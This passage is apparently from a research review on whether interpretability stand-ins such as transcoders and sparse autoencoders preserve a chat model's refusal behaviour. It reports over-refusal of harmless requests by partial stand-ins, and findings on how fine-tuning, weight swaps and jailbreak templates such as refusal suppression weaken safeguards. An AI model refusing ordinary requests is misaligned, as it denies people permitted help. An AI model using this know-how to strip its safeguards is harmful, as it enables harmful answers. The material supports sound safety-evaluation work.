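In the largest transcoder, only about 2% of features recurred, and nearly half of those matched a neuron that researchers could have read directly from the original model. Many of the others had barely changed during training. For features that matched no neuron, the median cosine similarity between the encoder vector and its random starting value was 0.48, compared with close to zero for features that matched one. Starting the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead raised the share of features that ended up resembling a neuron from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. The features such a transcoder learns therefore depend a good deal on its starting values.

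The result is much weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, which make up most of the public transcoders in the study. Of 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features had no matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these are. Checking for recurrence is best at ruling out features that arise by chance, but it doesn't prove that a feature is faithful. Olah's memorising feature would probably return in every run because repeated data causes it, and so would a CLT's shortcuts, because the training objective rewards them.

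Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, this time using public JumpReLU transcoders. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of one term for each active feature, so they could measure groups of features separately:

$$J_{\text{TC}}=\sum_{f\,\text{active}}d_f\,e_f^{\top},\qquad\text{alignment}=\frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},J_{\text{TC}}\rangle}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

Here $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the feature's encoder and decoder vectors. Alignment is 1 for Jacobians that are identical up to scale and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. A low overall score is not necessarily a fault, given Olah's point about superposition. The gap between the two groups is more concerning, because a feature that captures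 part of the layer's real computation should improve the match.

This might explain why pruned neurons with a trained linear correction beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU. If many features improve the reconstruction without following the layer's computation, they could lower FVU but do little to improve the output. The comparison was not quite even, though, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence but used existing transcoders without further training. Similar fine-tuning also helped GPT-2's transcoders in the joint project, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the extra training.

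Features that match no neuron can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase, compared with almost none for single neurons. The verb features that Lange and colleagues found were also useful, since changing them had the expected effect on Gemma.

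The study covers only base models, so it doesn't show whether refusal-related features match neurons or recur. Its Jacobian test is first-order, so it captures only how the layer responds to very small changes. Turning off a feature completely is a large change, and the original may respond in ways the Jacobian doesn't predict.

### Making the same change in both models

An intervention check tests large changes directly. The researcher changes a feature in the stand-in, makes the same change in the original by adding or subtracting the feature's decoder vector from the activations, and compares the effects on later layers and the output. With a CLT, a feature may write to layers 2 and 3 when, in the original, part of what happens in layer 3 results from layer 2. Adding both vectors would count that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance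 and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer.

The local replacement model matched the original model reasonably well over short distances. One layer after a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew with each further layer. The direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, while its size could become badly wrong, possibly because the local replacement model holds normalisation fixed. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence that attribution graphs assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

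The best test of a graph is whether it correctly predicts effects several steps away, because an intervention is almost certain to confirm its direct edges. If a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C, a researcher can suppress A and check whether C weakens. The strength of the intervention also matters, because a strong one shows what the feature's direction can do to the model, which may be more than it does in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value before the output changed.

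### A test case: planning a rhyme

The effect of an intervention can depend on details such as where it is applied. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending, but only when done at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model plans its rhymes.

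Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public CLTs in seven combinations. In every combination, the intervention worked only at a single position at or next to the end of the prompt, right before the rhyming word. The restriction to one position seemed to match the earlier result, but intervening at line breaks had no effect. In a larger set of 444 trials at a fixed strength, 247 had a detectable effect, always at the last token.

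An effect at the last token is weak evidence of planning, because adding a feature's output vector just before the model chooses a word makes the feature's associated word more likely, whether or not the model normally uses that feature to choose it. Most randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the last token, though a much smaller one. The features that Jacopin tried to suppress were not active there, so "suppressing" them only pushed the model away from certain words. Only two of the seven combinations raised the new word's probability enough to change the text, to 48% and 85%.

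Jacopin then moved the end of the prompt back to the line break, so that the model had to write the whole last line, and sampled 8,640 lines. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the line break made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed much the same. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out.", still rhymed with "about" as the poem required. When Jacopin left out every line that contained "around", the number of lines that rhymed with it fell from 17 to 0. With those lines included, the number rose from 21 to 38, because a line could qualify by repeating the word. Jacopin chose the stricter count after seeing the data, but an ordinary success measure would have counted this side effect of the intervention as planning.

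All of these tests depend on having the right features. Anthropic's researchers found theirs by tracing a particular completion backwards through an attribution graph. Jacopin had no such tool for these CLTs and searched for features whose output favours a rhyming word. That method tends to find features for outputting a word immediately, and could easily miss a feature that represents a plan to output it later.

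The last experiment avoids this problem by using no stand-in. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin then copied Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, which should carry over any plan stored there. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The copied activations differed between the poems, and the new line began with the other poem's rhyme word more often than before, so the line break holds some information about the rhyme, but the model doesn't seem to use it to choose the rhyme.

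These results are compatible with the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a far larger model. Evidence from models of intermediate size suggests that planning may depend on scale. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict the coming rhyme. The probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage at the line break.

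Size is probably not the only factor. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is active on the line break in the middle of a couplet, where a plan would be useful, but not on the one at the end. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, is not active on line breaks. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models begin the second line with little planning, then attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme as they approach the end of the second. A model can therefore write a rhyming line without having planned it, and a mechanism found in one model still needs to be tested for in another.

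Jacopin's copying experiment would be a good way to find where planning begins, because it needs no transcoder and works on any model the researcher can run. Gemma 2 9B is the natural model to try next. *What's the plan?* reports that steering at the line break changes this model's rhymes, so copying the activations there should change them too if the model stores its plan at that point.

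## Testing whether refusal survives

How much a simplification endangers refusal depends on which parts of the model produce refusal. Recent studies suggest that attention layers play a large part in recognising harmful requests, while MLP layers are mainly responsible for turning that recognition into a refusal. If so, refusal is at particular risk in stand-ins that replace the MLP layers, as all those built from transcoders do.

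### The refusal direction

Much of this research uses the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* described in 2024. To compute it, a researcher runs a chat model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, records the residual stream $h$ at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the two averages:

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\text{harm}}}h(p)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\text{safe}}}h(p)$$

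If the activations average (5, 2, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 2, 2) on harmless ones, then $r$ is (4, 0, −1). Adding this direction to a model's activations causes refusals. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests for three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the direction added, the models refused 97 to 100% of harmless requests. Other researchers have found several directions that affect refusal, so $r$ is a useful summary but probably not a complete description.

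Results depend heavily on which token the activations come from. Cheng and colleagues got their best directions from the last few tokens of the prompt, which belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn at many points in models' answers and trained simple classifiers on the activations there. These classifiers distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy and consistently outperformed classifiers that read the last ordinary token of the answer.

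This is a problem for stand-ins trained on web text, where such markers rarely occur. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, left the markers out of their interventions because these tokens generally differ from the text their SAEs were trained on. The tokens that carry the clearest refusal signal may therefore be among those an off-the-shelf SAE or transcoder handles worst. An average over all tokens would barely reflect this, because a chat contains only a few markers per turn.

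### Where models recognise harm and where they refuse

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared the base and chat versions of 18 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They examined the update that each attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier on each update to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. To measure refusal, they converted the stream into logits partway through the model, using the final normalization and the unembedding, and calculated

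$$\text{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{v\in\mathcal R}e^{z_v(h)}-\log\sum_{v\in\mathcal C}e^{z_v(h)}$$

where $z_v(h)$ is the logit of token $v$, $\mathcal R$ is a set of tokens associated with refusing and $\mathcal C$ is a set associated with complying. If an update raises this score more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, it pushes the model to refuse harmful requests in particular.

The classifiers could recognise harmful prompts from both attention and MLP updates, but attention updates gave better results on average in all 36 models, especially in early layers. MLP layers contributed more than attention to refusal in all 18 chat models. The base models already recognised harm about as well as the chat models did, so post-training mainly strengthened the step from recognition to refusal. It also moved that step to later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the MLP layers'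 positive contribution to refusal in the median base model and 64% in the median chat model.

Weng and colleagues also intervened on early attention layers, which shifted the refusal score at the end of the model. Resetting the later MLP updates to their original values removed much of that shift. This is evidence that the late MLP layers use the output of the early attention layers, and that the two measurements reflect parts of the same process.

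The emphasis on late layers may come partly from the measurement. The unembedding is designed to read the last layer's output, so a middle layer could contribute to a refusal in a form that later layers have to translate first, and the score would miss it. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used a method without this problem. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted refusals. For each benchmark they chose 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered:

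| Weights copied | Qwen pair: refusals out of 30 on three benchmarks | Llama pair: refusals out of 30 on the same benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| Last five layers, both kinds | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. They should have some advantage, because these models have more than four times as many MLP weights as attention weights. On one benchmark in the Llama pair, however, the MLP weights restored only 4 of 30 refusals.

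When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 helped most on every benchmark in both pairs. These layers come before the middle of the models, which have 28 and 32 layers. Copying only the late layers did little. One explanation that fits both studies is that middle layers detect that a refusal is needed and late layers produce the wording, but neither study tests this directly. Until someone does, checking a transcoder stand-in only in the late layers would be unwise.

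Cheng and colleagues added the refusal direction at a middle layer while freezing every attention pattern at the values it had without the addition. The models still refused 86 to 97% of harmless requests. When the researchers instead froze the content that attention heads copy, refusals fell to between 1 and 51%. Once a refusal signal is present, it seems to spread mainly by changing what heads copy rather than where they attend.

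That is encouraging for attribution graphs, which rely on frozen patterns. But the researchers supplied the refusal signal themselves, partway through the model, so the experiment skips an earlier stage of natural refusal, in which the model recognises the harm. A graph with frozen attention may therefore explain how a model carries out a refusal much better than why it classified the request as harmful. Converting a model to linear attention carries a different risk, because it replaces the early attention layers that seem to help most with recognition.

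### Two SAEs with nearly the same score

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that a good average score can hide poor coverage of refusal. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. One was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and the other on The Pile. Each had 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text, and all other settings were the same. They also put the text from The Pile inside the model's chat template, so that both SAEs were trained on the template's markers.

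On chat text, the two SAEs scored as follows:

| | Trained on chats | Trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Average active features per token | 57 | 75 |
| Loss recovered | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Increase in loss (nats) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Variance explained | 81.2% | 75.4% |

The SAE trained on chats is better on every measure, but someone who looked only at loss recovered could easily have treated them as interchangeable. To find out how well each one represented refusal, Kissane and colleagues passed the activations from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each SAE and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. In terms of the SAE's features, the reconstructed direction is

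$$\hat r=\sum_i\big(\bar z_i^{\text{harm}}-\bar z_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\,d_i$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on each set of instructions and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. The SAE trained on chats gave a direction much closer to the true one.

They then tested how many features from each SAE it took to approximate the true direction. They ranked the features by the size of the difference in brackets, kept the top few, and used linear regression to find the mixture of their decoder vectors that best matched the direction. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to match it better than a single feature from the chat SAE did, a larger gap than the table above suggests.

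The features also had different meanings. The chat SAE's top feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-text SAE's top features were harder to interpret, and one often responded to line breaks in text about chemistry. Its feature closest to the refusal direction often responded to harmful words, such as "bomb" and "terrorists". A researcher using this SAE to study refusal could easily conclude that the model filters on keywords, the same mistake as in the earlier poisoned dog example. Kissane and colleagues also found that intervening on the chat SAE's closest feature had more influence on whether the model refused than intervening on the web-text SAE's.

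To see whether the training text or the model mattered more, the researchers trained two more SAEs on activations from the base version of Qwen. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. Someone building an SAE on a limited budget should therefore probably focus on choosing the right text first. Even a chat SAE trained only on users' instructions, without the answers, beat the web-text SAE on this test with a quarter as many tokens.

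Kissane and colleagues suggest this happens because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few requests for help with them, so using one of an SAE's limited number of features for such requests brings little benefit. The same reasoning should apply to transcoders, though they weren't tested in this study. The study was an interim report on one small model, with one SAE of an older design for each combination. A much larger dictionary might have room for rare features even when trained on web text.

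### Later tests of whether SAEs cover refusal

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B with a newer, TopK design. Their SAE had 65,536 features and learned from 2 billion tokens of web text processed by the base model. They then took the features whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions and looked for the best mixture of them:

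| Features used | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.51 |

A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the mixture accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2\approx0.26$). The SAE did much better on the general measure of reconstruction. Across six models, FVU worsened by only 7 to 8% between base activations on web text and chat activations on chat text. The comparison isn't quite fair to the SAE, because it can use all its features to reconstruct activations, while the refusal test allowed only 64 and required positive weights. Still, a short list of features would leave most of refusal unexplained.

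When Galichin and colleagues added the incomplete, 64-feature version of the direction to the chat model's activations, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests. A version made from 64 features chosen in the same way from the base model's activations produced refusals less than 5% of the time. Only five features appeared in both sets. They conclude that post-training teaches a model to refuse partly by using existing features in new situations. This fits with Kissane and colleagues' success with a base model and chat text, and it means that an SAE from a base model may still be useful for studying refusal. But the features to examine are those that become active in the chat model, and these are hard to predict from the base model.

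Published scores may not help much in choosing among reasonable SAEs. Assogba and colleagues used SAE features to make four chat models better at refusing disguised harmful requests without damaging their general abilities. They also compared 13 SAEs of varying sparsity for the same layer of a Gemma 2 model, and found that neither sparsity nor FVU consistently predicted which would work best. The researchers expect that a very bad SAE would still do worse, so the scores may help rule out poor candidates.

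The feature labels were not much help either. Effective steering usually needed tens or hundreds of features, and many of those Assogba and colleagues selected in Llama 3.1 8B had no obvious connection with harm. The automatic descriptions of the top 25 included "references to health-conscious beverage options" and Java classes, so someone searching the labels for words like "danger" would have missed these features. The researchers also added the SAE's error term back after each change. Their results therefore show that the features are useful for controlling the original model, but not that the model would still refuse if the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations.

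### Stand-ins that refuse too much

A stand-in can also resist jailbreaks better than the model it represents. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that inserting SAEs into six models cut the median success rate of jailbreaks from 55% to 19%. Tests on a stand-in can therefore overstate the original model's robustness.

A partial copy can also refuse too many harmless requests. In Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair, copying all the safety-trained MLP weights produced 11 refusals on 30 harmless prompts, while copying the attention weights produced none. In five of six searches, adding another group of safety-trained MLP layers sometimes reduced the number of harmful prompts that the model refused, and selected groups could outperform the full set. Researchers therefore can't assume that a partial stand-in will refuse less than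 a complete one, or that improving one layer will bring the refusal rate closer to the original's.

Weng and colleagues found that harmless prompts which models wrongly refuse tend to have stronger recognition signals than those they answer normally, and usually stronger refusal signals too. A stand-in that slightly exaggerates either signal might handle obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests correctly but refuse many in between, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Tests on harmful requests alone would miss these extra refusals, or even make the stand-in look like an improvement.

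### Why fine-tuning can weaken refusal

Removing LayerNorm from a chat model would require fine-tuning, which could weaken refusal even if refusal did not depend on LayerNorm. Zong and colleagues cite earlier findings that small later updates can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. LayerNorm removal takes more than a small update. For GPT-2 XL it used about 400 million tokens of web text, whereas the safety training of the model in Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair used about 15,000 examples. Even if these examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, the web text would contain more than 25 times as many tokens.

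The weight-copying results give some idea of what might happen, because a model with safety-trained attention weights and the other model's MLP weights is an extreme case of fine-tuning that has undone safety training in the MLP layers. This model refused between 2 and 10 of 30 harmful prompts in the Qwen pair, and between 0 and 5 in the Llama pair. Ordinary fine-tuning would presumably move the weights only part of the way back, but the uneven effect of adding layers suggests that refusal might not decline gradually or predictably.

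Fine-tuning may leave a model's ability to recognise harm largely intact. Weng and colleagues found that base models already recognise harm, and Zhang and colleagues report that their method for detecting harmful conversations from the model's own activations kept working after further fine-tuning. A strong harmfulness signal in a LayerNorm-free chat model would therefore be weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. The researcher would have to give it such requests and see how it responds.

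A sensible precaution would be to include conversations with refusals in the fine-tuning text and have the original model write the answers, since refusals written by a different model could teach the stand-in to refuse in the wrong cases. A fine-tuned copy that keeps its LayerNorm, like the ones Baroni and colleagues made for GPT-2, would show how much of any loss of refusal comes from the fine-tuning.

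### What attribution graphs have shown

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also traced rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the most detailed accounts of refusal from a stand-in. In one example, a user asks Haiku for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, and Haiku declines. In the stand-in's graph, features for this specific danger feed into more general features for harmful requests, which promote a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many specific dangers in pretraining and that fine-tuning then combined them into the general features.

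Declining to answer for lack of knowledge works differently in their graphs. Features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks Haiku a question, and features for familiar people or things suppress them. Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, Haiku named one that he did not write.

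Under these two accounts, a poor stand-in would fail in different ways. If a transcoder misses the features for harmful requests, the stand-in should stop refusing those requests. If it misses the features for familiar names, the stand-in should fall back on its default and decline questions that the original answers. A stand-in could therefore refuse fewer harmful requests while declining more factual questions, and an overall refusal rate might hide both changes.

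The local replacement model's own refusals are weak evidence for these accounts because of its error terms. Interventions provide stronger evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports activating, suppressing or swapping groups of features inside the original model and checking whether the effects matched the graph. For example, activating the features for a known answer on the question about Michael Batkin made Haiku invent a sport. This supports the claim that such features influence whether Haiku answers, though they may not play the same role for every kind of question.

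### Answerability in different settings

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a feature that detects unanswerable questions in one setting also works in others. They used public SAEs with 131,000 features for the chat version of Gemma 2. They first looked for single features that indicated whether a passage contained the answer to a question about it. They then tried those features on equations with a missing value, such as asking for $n\times t$ when the text gives only $n$ and $u$, and on questions about the age of a person who might be a celebrity or someone unknown.

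The best features were about 80% accurate on the kind of question used to find them, compared with about 90% for linear classifiers trained on the full residual stream. Their accuracy varied widely on other kinds of question. Several features did well on the equations and a few did fairly well on the celebrities, but they did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The linear classifiers were also unreliable on new kinds of question, including the celebrities, where they did badly, so the problem isn't confined to SAEs. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original kind of question, but did no better than the best single feature on other kinds.

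An earlier layer did have good features for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but they were different from the ones found by searching on passages. A researcher who finds one good feature for "can't answer" may therefore have found a feature for only one kind of unanswerable question. The study measured whether activations reveal that a question is unanswerable, not whether Gemma declines to answer it, so it can't show how much the model relies on any of these features. But it gives a good reason to test a stand-in on several kinds of unanswerable question before concluding that it has kept the original's ability to decline.

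### The missing measurement

No published study seems to report how often a full replacement model, in which transcoders replace every MLP layer of a chat model, refuses harmful requests. Comparing that rate with the original model's is the most direct test of whether refusal survives. The studies of refusal described here instead examine directions, features or weights in original models, insert an SAE at a single point, or use graphs that include error terms.

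The test looks feasible because Hu and colleagues already let their transcoder-based stand-in for a reasoning model write its own long answers. They draw attribution graphs for those answers rather than the original model's, so the graphs need no error terms. A graph of a refusal that the stand-in wrote would not need them either, but the researcher would still have to check it by intervening on the original model.

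Such a test needs careful scoring because a damaged model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. Galichin and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether a response was harmful. Suppose a stand-in refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, answers 5 and produces repetitive nonsense for the other 35. The classifier might label 95% of its responses safe, close to the original's score, although more than a third of the refusals have been lost. Zong and colleagues read every response and distinguished explicit refusals from other safe answers. Anyone building a stand-in should do something similar and count nonsense separately.

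If refusals do disappear, the measurements that Weng and colleagues used could help locate the problem. A builder could run the original and the stand-in on the same harmful requests, test whether harm is still readable from the attention updates, and measure how much each replaced MLP layer raises the refusal score. If harm is still readable but the late layers no longer raise the score, their transcoders probably need more training on chat text. If harm has become less readable, the errors started earlier. Restoring the original MLP layers a few at a time would then show which replacements caused the loss, though the weight-copying results suggest that the refusal rate may not recover steadily.

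## Deciding whether a stand-in can support a safety claim

Nobody seems to have published a refusal rate for a full replacement model, so anyone who wants to draw safety conclusions from one has to test it first. How strict the test should be depends on the claim. A stand-in that loses 2% of refusals may be fine for studying how refusal usually works, but not for estimating how often the original model answers requests it should refuse.

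### A procedure

1. Write down the claim and the behaviour it depends on. "This feature makes the model refuse malware requests" requires a stand-in that refuses such requests by the same steps as the original. "The model gives doubtful diagnoses a low probability" depends on calibration, so the test needs ECE and entropy instead. Decide now how large a difference from the original would undermine the claim.
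2. Choose a simplification that leaves alone the parts most likely to carry the behaviour. For confidence in GPT-2, keep the final LayerNorm. For the step from recognising harm to refusing, keep the MLP layers and simplify something else. A researcher who wants to study those MLP layers has to replace them anyway, and should plan for more testing.
3. Fix the test prompts before building the stand-in, and keep them out of its training text (which should still include other chats with refusals). Use harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble them, to catch a stand-in that refuses too much.
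4. Run the original model more than once. Even if it always picks the most likely token, rounding on a GPU can depend on which requests share a batch, and a tiny difference can change an answer. The reruns show how many answers change without any simplification.
5. Give a copy of the original the same fine-tuning without the simplification. For LayerNorm removal, the copy keeps its LayerNorm. Transcoders leave the original's weights alone, so the nearest equivalent is a copy whose MLP layers get ordinary training on the same text.
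6. Let every model write its own answers, and compare them prompt by prompt. Next-token agreement is no substitute. Count refusals, harmful answers and nonsense separately, using judges who don't know which model wrote what.
7. Confirm any proposed mechanism in the original. If a graph attributes refusals to a feature, suppress the feature there and see whether refusals fall, then repeat with random directions for comparison. Comparing Jacobians can help decide which features deserve the effort.

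A reviewer can check a finished paper against the same list. If the paper reports only next-token agreement and an attribution graph, its account of refusal is a hypothesis about the original model, even if the graph looks plausible.

### A worked case

Suppose the original refuses 380 of 400 harmful prompts and the stand-in refuses 372. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt gives this table:

| | Stand-in refuses | Stand-in does not refuse |
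|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 366 | 14 |
| Original does not refuse | 6 | 14 |

The stand-in has lost 14 refusals and gained 6. McNemar's test uses only these 20 prompts, because the other 380 contain no information about which model refuses more. If the two models were equally inclined to refuse, each of the 20 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

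$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{20}=\frac{2\times 60{,}460}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.12$$

Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the value is below 0.05, so this is not clear evidence that the stand-in refuses less. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact version of the test, used here, is too cautious and that a variant called mid-p works better. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives about 0.08 here, which leads to the same conclusion. The researcher should choose the version before seeing the data, because the choice could decide the result in a closer case.

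Both models answered the same prompts, so their answers are paired. Treating the two sets as unrelated samples would ignore this pairing and give a p-value of about 0.23.

None of this shows that the stand-in is as good as the original. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the net loss of refusals is

$$\frac{14-6}{400}\pm1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{20-8^2/400}}{400}=0.020\pm0.022$$

The true change could range from a gain of 0.2 percentage points to a loss of 4.2. If the researcher had decided in advance that a loss of up to 3 points was acceptable, the test would not have shown whether the true loss was within that limit. More prompts would help. If 800 prompts gave the same proportions, with 28 refusals lost and 12 gained, the p-value would fall to about 0.02.

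If rerunning the original changes about 20 answers, as switching to the stand-in did, the stand-in may be no different from the original on this test. If rerunning changes only 3, the stand-in responds differently to many individual prompts, even though its overall refusal rate is similar. That would be a serious problem for someone who wants to explain why the original refused a particular request.

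The 14 lost refusals are also worth reading. If ten of them are malware requests, the stand-in may have a specific gap that the overall rate does not show. But a researcher who checks enough categories will find one that looks bad by chance, so the next step would be to test the stand-in on new malware requests.

### When a test finds no failures

Now suppose the stand-in refuses all of 300 harmful prompts. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is $q$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

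$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which is common in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that a drug never causes it. If a chatbot receives a million harmful requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

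Even that limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. Attackers also keep trying prompts until one works, so a low average failure rate may be a poor guide to how well the model resists them.

### SafeStart as a model of method

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this procedure to a simplification made for speed. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Running only some of the picked experts makes the model faster, and engineers usually check that the model is still accurate. This simplification doesn't make the model easier to interpret, so the results can't predict how many refusals a transcoder stand-in would lose, but the testing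 method would work just as well on one.

The researchers gave 472 harmful requests to nine models, first with all the usual experts and then, in the main test, with about two-thirds of them. Each request appeared on its own and inside two jailbreak templates. One template, refusal suppression, forbids apologies and disclaimers. Two automated judges, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, labelled the answers. Two people also labelled 587 of the answers without knowing which version had produced each one, and they agreed on whether an answer was harmful 97% of the time. The researchers counted how many answers changed from safe to harmful and how many changed from harmful to safe, and applied McNemar's exact test.

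To measure noise, they reran the original models four times with the prompts in a different order. In the seven models of the main analysis, as many as 12.5% of the labels changed in a single rerun, but the net change in harmful answers never exceeded 2.75 percentage points. One run of the original may not be enough for a comparison. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which they added later, all four reruns under refusal suppression gave fewer harmful answers than the first run, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The largest of these differences had a p-value of about 0.0005, although only the order of the prompts had changed. Comparing a simplified model with that first run alone would have understated any loss of refusal.

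Removing experts significantly increased harmful answers under refusal suppression in three of the seven models, while two others, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer. The largest increase was in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 46.6% to 65.0% of requests. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by less than two points in all three models that became less safe, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. A larger loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Compressing Qwen1.5-MoE's weights to 4 bits reduced accuracy more than removing experts did, but the rate of harmful answers fell by 8.5 points.

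The prompt-by-prompt comparison matters because the overall rate of harmful answers can stay the same while individual answers change. On plain requests, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate was 7.6% both before and after the change, but 14 answers had turned harmful and 14 had turned safe. Rerunning the original model changed only 9 labels in total.

Using two judges was also worthwhile. When the researchers cut Qwen3 from eight experts per token to two, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose by 30 points according to Llama Guard 3, but by only 1.5 according to the HarmBench classifier. The model had mostly stopped working, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 93% to 3%. Of the 147 answers that Llama Guard 3 newly labelled harmful, 67 were largely repeated text. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the human labels confirmed most of the increase (13.6 points instead of 18.4). For DeepSeek-V2-Lite,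 they showed a rise of only 2.5 points (p = 0.09), so that result is less certain than the automated labels suggest.

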